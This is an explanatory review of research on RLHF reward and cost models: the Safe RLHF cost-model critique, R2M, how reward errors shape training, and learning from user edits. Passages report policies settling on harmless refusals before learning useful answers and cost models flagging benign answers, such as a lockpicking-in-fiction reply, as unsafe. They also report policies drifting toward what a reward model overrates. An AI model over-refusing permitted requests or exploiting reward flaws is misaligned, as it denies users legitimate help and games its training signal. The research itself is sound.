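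Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model has a structural flaw. When people rank two harmless answers, they must mark one as more harmful, and training raises its predicted cost. A prompt with *k* answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* safety labels. With five answers, there are ten comparisons and five labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's predicted cost above 0.

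They support this with a small calculation. One safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and people consistently judge a second safe answer to be more harmful. If the loss weights this ranking twice as heavily as the second answer's "safe" label, it is lowest when the second answer scores about 0.1, just on the unsafe side.

The loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down instead includes both safety labels in every comparison, so an answer that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. In the example, the ranking and the label then have equal weight, and the second answer settles at −0.45, which is still safe. More comparisons of the same kind don't change this, because they add equally to the weight of the ranking and the label. A safe answer could still end up above 0 if people ranked it as more harmful than an answer they had marked unsafe, or if the neural network could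 not tell it apart from unsafe answers.

A second calculation in the paper puts the safe answer where the original loss has the more harmful one, so a correct ranking gets a large penalty. With the answers in the right places, the ranking part of the loss is about 0.03 instead of 3.55.

The criticism is still partly right, because ranking does keep the second answer closer to the unsafe side than its label alone would, and the policy is penalized for the difference whenever the weight on cost is above zero. This is a fault only if the ranking doesn't reflect a real difference in harm.

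### Safe answers with unsafe scores

Pandit and colleagues also give examples of the cost model's mistakes. A user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the answer said that this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The cost model scored it 0.80, on the unsafe side. Another answer, which refused to help someone obtain sensitive government data and called the idea dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the whole answer.

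In a larger test on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. If the loss caused the problem, it should have lowered their accuracy too. Because the model flagged almost every answer, its scores may be too high for the cut-off, perhaps because the two groups tested different versions or computed the scores differently.

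For their own method, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels, without rankings. With the same training data, it classified 97% of the 1,000 examples correctly. They also replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, which applies only while average predicted cost is above the limit. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty. The table shows the share of answers that people judged safe.

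| Cost model | Price of cost | Their own test prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | adjustable | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Each change helped, and together they helped much more. But the experiment does not show that removing the rankings caused the improvement, because the new classifier also started from a chat model that already had safety training. It also learned from 2,500 examples that the researchers had chosen to include attacks and harmless uses of alarming words. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's scores as the cost, and found them much less effective at reducing harm than their combined loss.

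The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem that, for a fixed penalty weight, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most the highest reward divided by that weight. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the weight is 20, the excess is at most 0.5, which is half of the 0-to-1 cost scale. A higher weight tightens the bound, but Pandit and colleagues found that many answers became less helpful at a weight of 30. The theorem also covers only predicted cost.

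### Why a fixed reward model becomes less reliable

A reward or cost model is trained on answers from earlier policies. As the policy changes during training, its answers become less like those examples and drift towards whatever that model overrates, such as length. Fresh labels can correct this, but collecting them and retraining a large reward model after every update would be very expensive.

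*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, an update that takes less compute. While the policy writes an answer, its neural network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each part of a word. Huang and colleagues found that answers with similar hidden states tended to get similar reward scores and the same preference labels. R2M therefore passes these hidden states to the reward model, which otherwise receives only the text.

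R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and R2M stores the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model summarises each answer's text as a list of numbers. A small added network uses this summary to pick out relevant information from the hidden states, and produces a second summary.
3. A final layer turns a weighted mix of the two summaries into a score. The mix starts with only the text summary and gradually gives more weight to the second one.
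4. After the policy has trained on these scores, R2M collects its new hidden states and rescores the answers. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the answer with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

Step 4 updates only the small network and the final layer, so it adds little computation. A second loss term, weighted at 0.3, spreads the scores further apart. Without it, the scores can become almost identical late in training, when the policy's answers resemble each other.

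The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the model won against reference answers, corrected for answer length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Only the reward model's final layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M without updates to the reward model | 24.4% |
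| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The gain depends on both the hidden states and the updates. R2M raised the win rate from 21.9% to 24.8% with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and from 75.3% to 81.6% with a third model on a summarisation task. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% after training alongside Qwen and to 78.6% after training alongside Llama.

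This is surprising because R2M uses no new human labels, and its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. The higher accuracy suggests that most of these pairs were in the right order and that the hidden states added useful information. But if the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, step 4 trains it to prefer that answer even more. R2M can help a reward model use what it has already learned as the policy changes, but it has no outside evidence to reveal a harm that both the policy and the reward model miss. The experiments used only rewards, with no cost model or cost limit.

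### Why some errors are harmless or even helpful

Shang and colleagues, who showed that errors on very unlikely answers have little effect, also found that some errors improve training. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and every other answer −1. At first the policy gives the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time.

Training reinforces an answer at a rate proportional to its probability and to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average, which here is about −0.82. The rate is 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.002 for the best one, so the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8. Progress nearly stops because the best answer is very rare and only 0.2 better than average. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy learns to give the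 best answer without first settling on the mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. This proof also assumes that the answers share no features. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

The same process makes some modest errors harmful. A bad answer with a mediocre score can trap the policy for a long time, even if the best answer still scores highest. In safety training, refusals could have this effect because they are harmless and easy to produce. A policy might settle on refusing before it learns to give answers that are both safe and useful.

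In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, each answer had to meet two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The model can learn from the stricter reward only if it sometimes meets both requirements by chance.

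These results explain why accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues tried a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's current average, since training is then unlikely to favour it. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared how well the two measures predicted improvement. The new measure usually predicted it better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They used another reward model in place of the true reward, so the comparison itself depends on a learned model.

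Cost models with the same accuracy can likewise produce policies that differ greatly in safety. Overestimating the cost of a mediocre answer may even speed up learning.

### User edits as a record of past costs

People who use a writing or coding assistant often correct its answers for their own purposes, which produces feedback without extra effort. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from these corrections. Each record contains the request, the assistant's answer and the user's edited version. The cost is the number of words the user added, deleted or replaced (the edit distance), divided by the length of the answer. If a user changes 20 words of a 100-word email, the cost is 0.2, and an unedited answer has a cost of 0.

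A developer can use these records in three ways. The assistant can learn to imitate the edited versions, it can learn to prefer each edited version to the original, or a cost model can learn to predict how much editing a new answer will need. To guard against underestimates for unfamiliar answers, Misra and colleagues define a cautious estimate:

1. Find the cost model that best fits the past edits.
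2. Keep every other cost model whose predictions for the past answers are close to those of the best one.
3. For a new answer, use the highest cost that any of these models predicts.

Suppose three cost models pass the second step. For a familiar kind of email, they predict costs of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, and the cautious estimate is the highest of these, 0.22. For an unusual email, they predict 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7. The policy will avoid the unusual email unless the record contains enough evidence that the email is good. If the true cost function is among the models that pass, the cautious estimate is never too low.

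Misra and colleagues prove that, given enough records, a policy trained on this estimate performs close to the best one. Halving the allowed gap in performance takes about four times as many records. The number needed also grows as the best policy differs more from the one that produced the records. Suppose the best policy would give a certain answer half the time and the old policy gave it 1% of the time. That answer alone contributes 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 to a factor that multiplies the number of records needed. If the old policy gave it only 0.1% of the time, the contribution is 250. If the old policy never gave the answer, the guarantee fails.

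The method remains theoretical, because searching through all the cost models that fit the data is impractical for neural networks. Misra and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments instead covered imitation, preferences and a combination of the two, using Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and a larger language model as the user. They also tested a way to use measured cost after training. The assistant switches between the three trained policies and chooses the one with the lowest

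average edit cost − α × √(ln t / N),

where *t* is the number of requests so far, N is how often it has used that policy, and α sets how much it explores. This rule is optimistic, the opposite of the cautious estimate. It gives rarely used policies the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable when a mistake costs the user only a few corrections.

The table shows the average edit cost over 200 requests. In the training records, "thorough" users corrected everything they disliked, while "partial" users corrected only some of it. The test user was always thorough.

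| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preferences | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching by measured cost | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did little to improve summaries when users had corrected only part of what they disliked, because the edited versions were still poor examples. Switching was never the best method, since it uses some requests to try worse policies, but its cost was never more than 0.16 above the best method's. The combined method's cost was also at most 0.16 above the best.

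Edit distance measures the user's effort, which can differ greatly from harm. Rewriting a stiff email may change half the words, while correcting a dangerous dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes only one word. Users also edit before they see the consequences, a weakness Liang and colleagues also found in immediate ratings. If users regularly overlook a wrong dose, even the cautious estimate of its cost will end up near 0.
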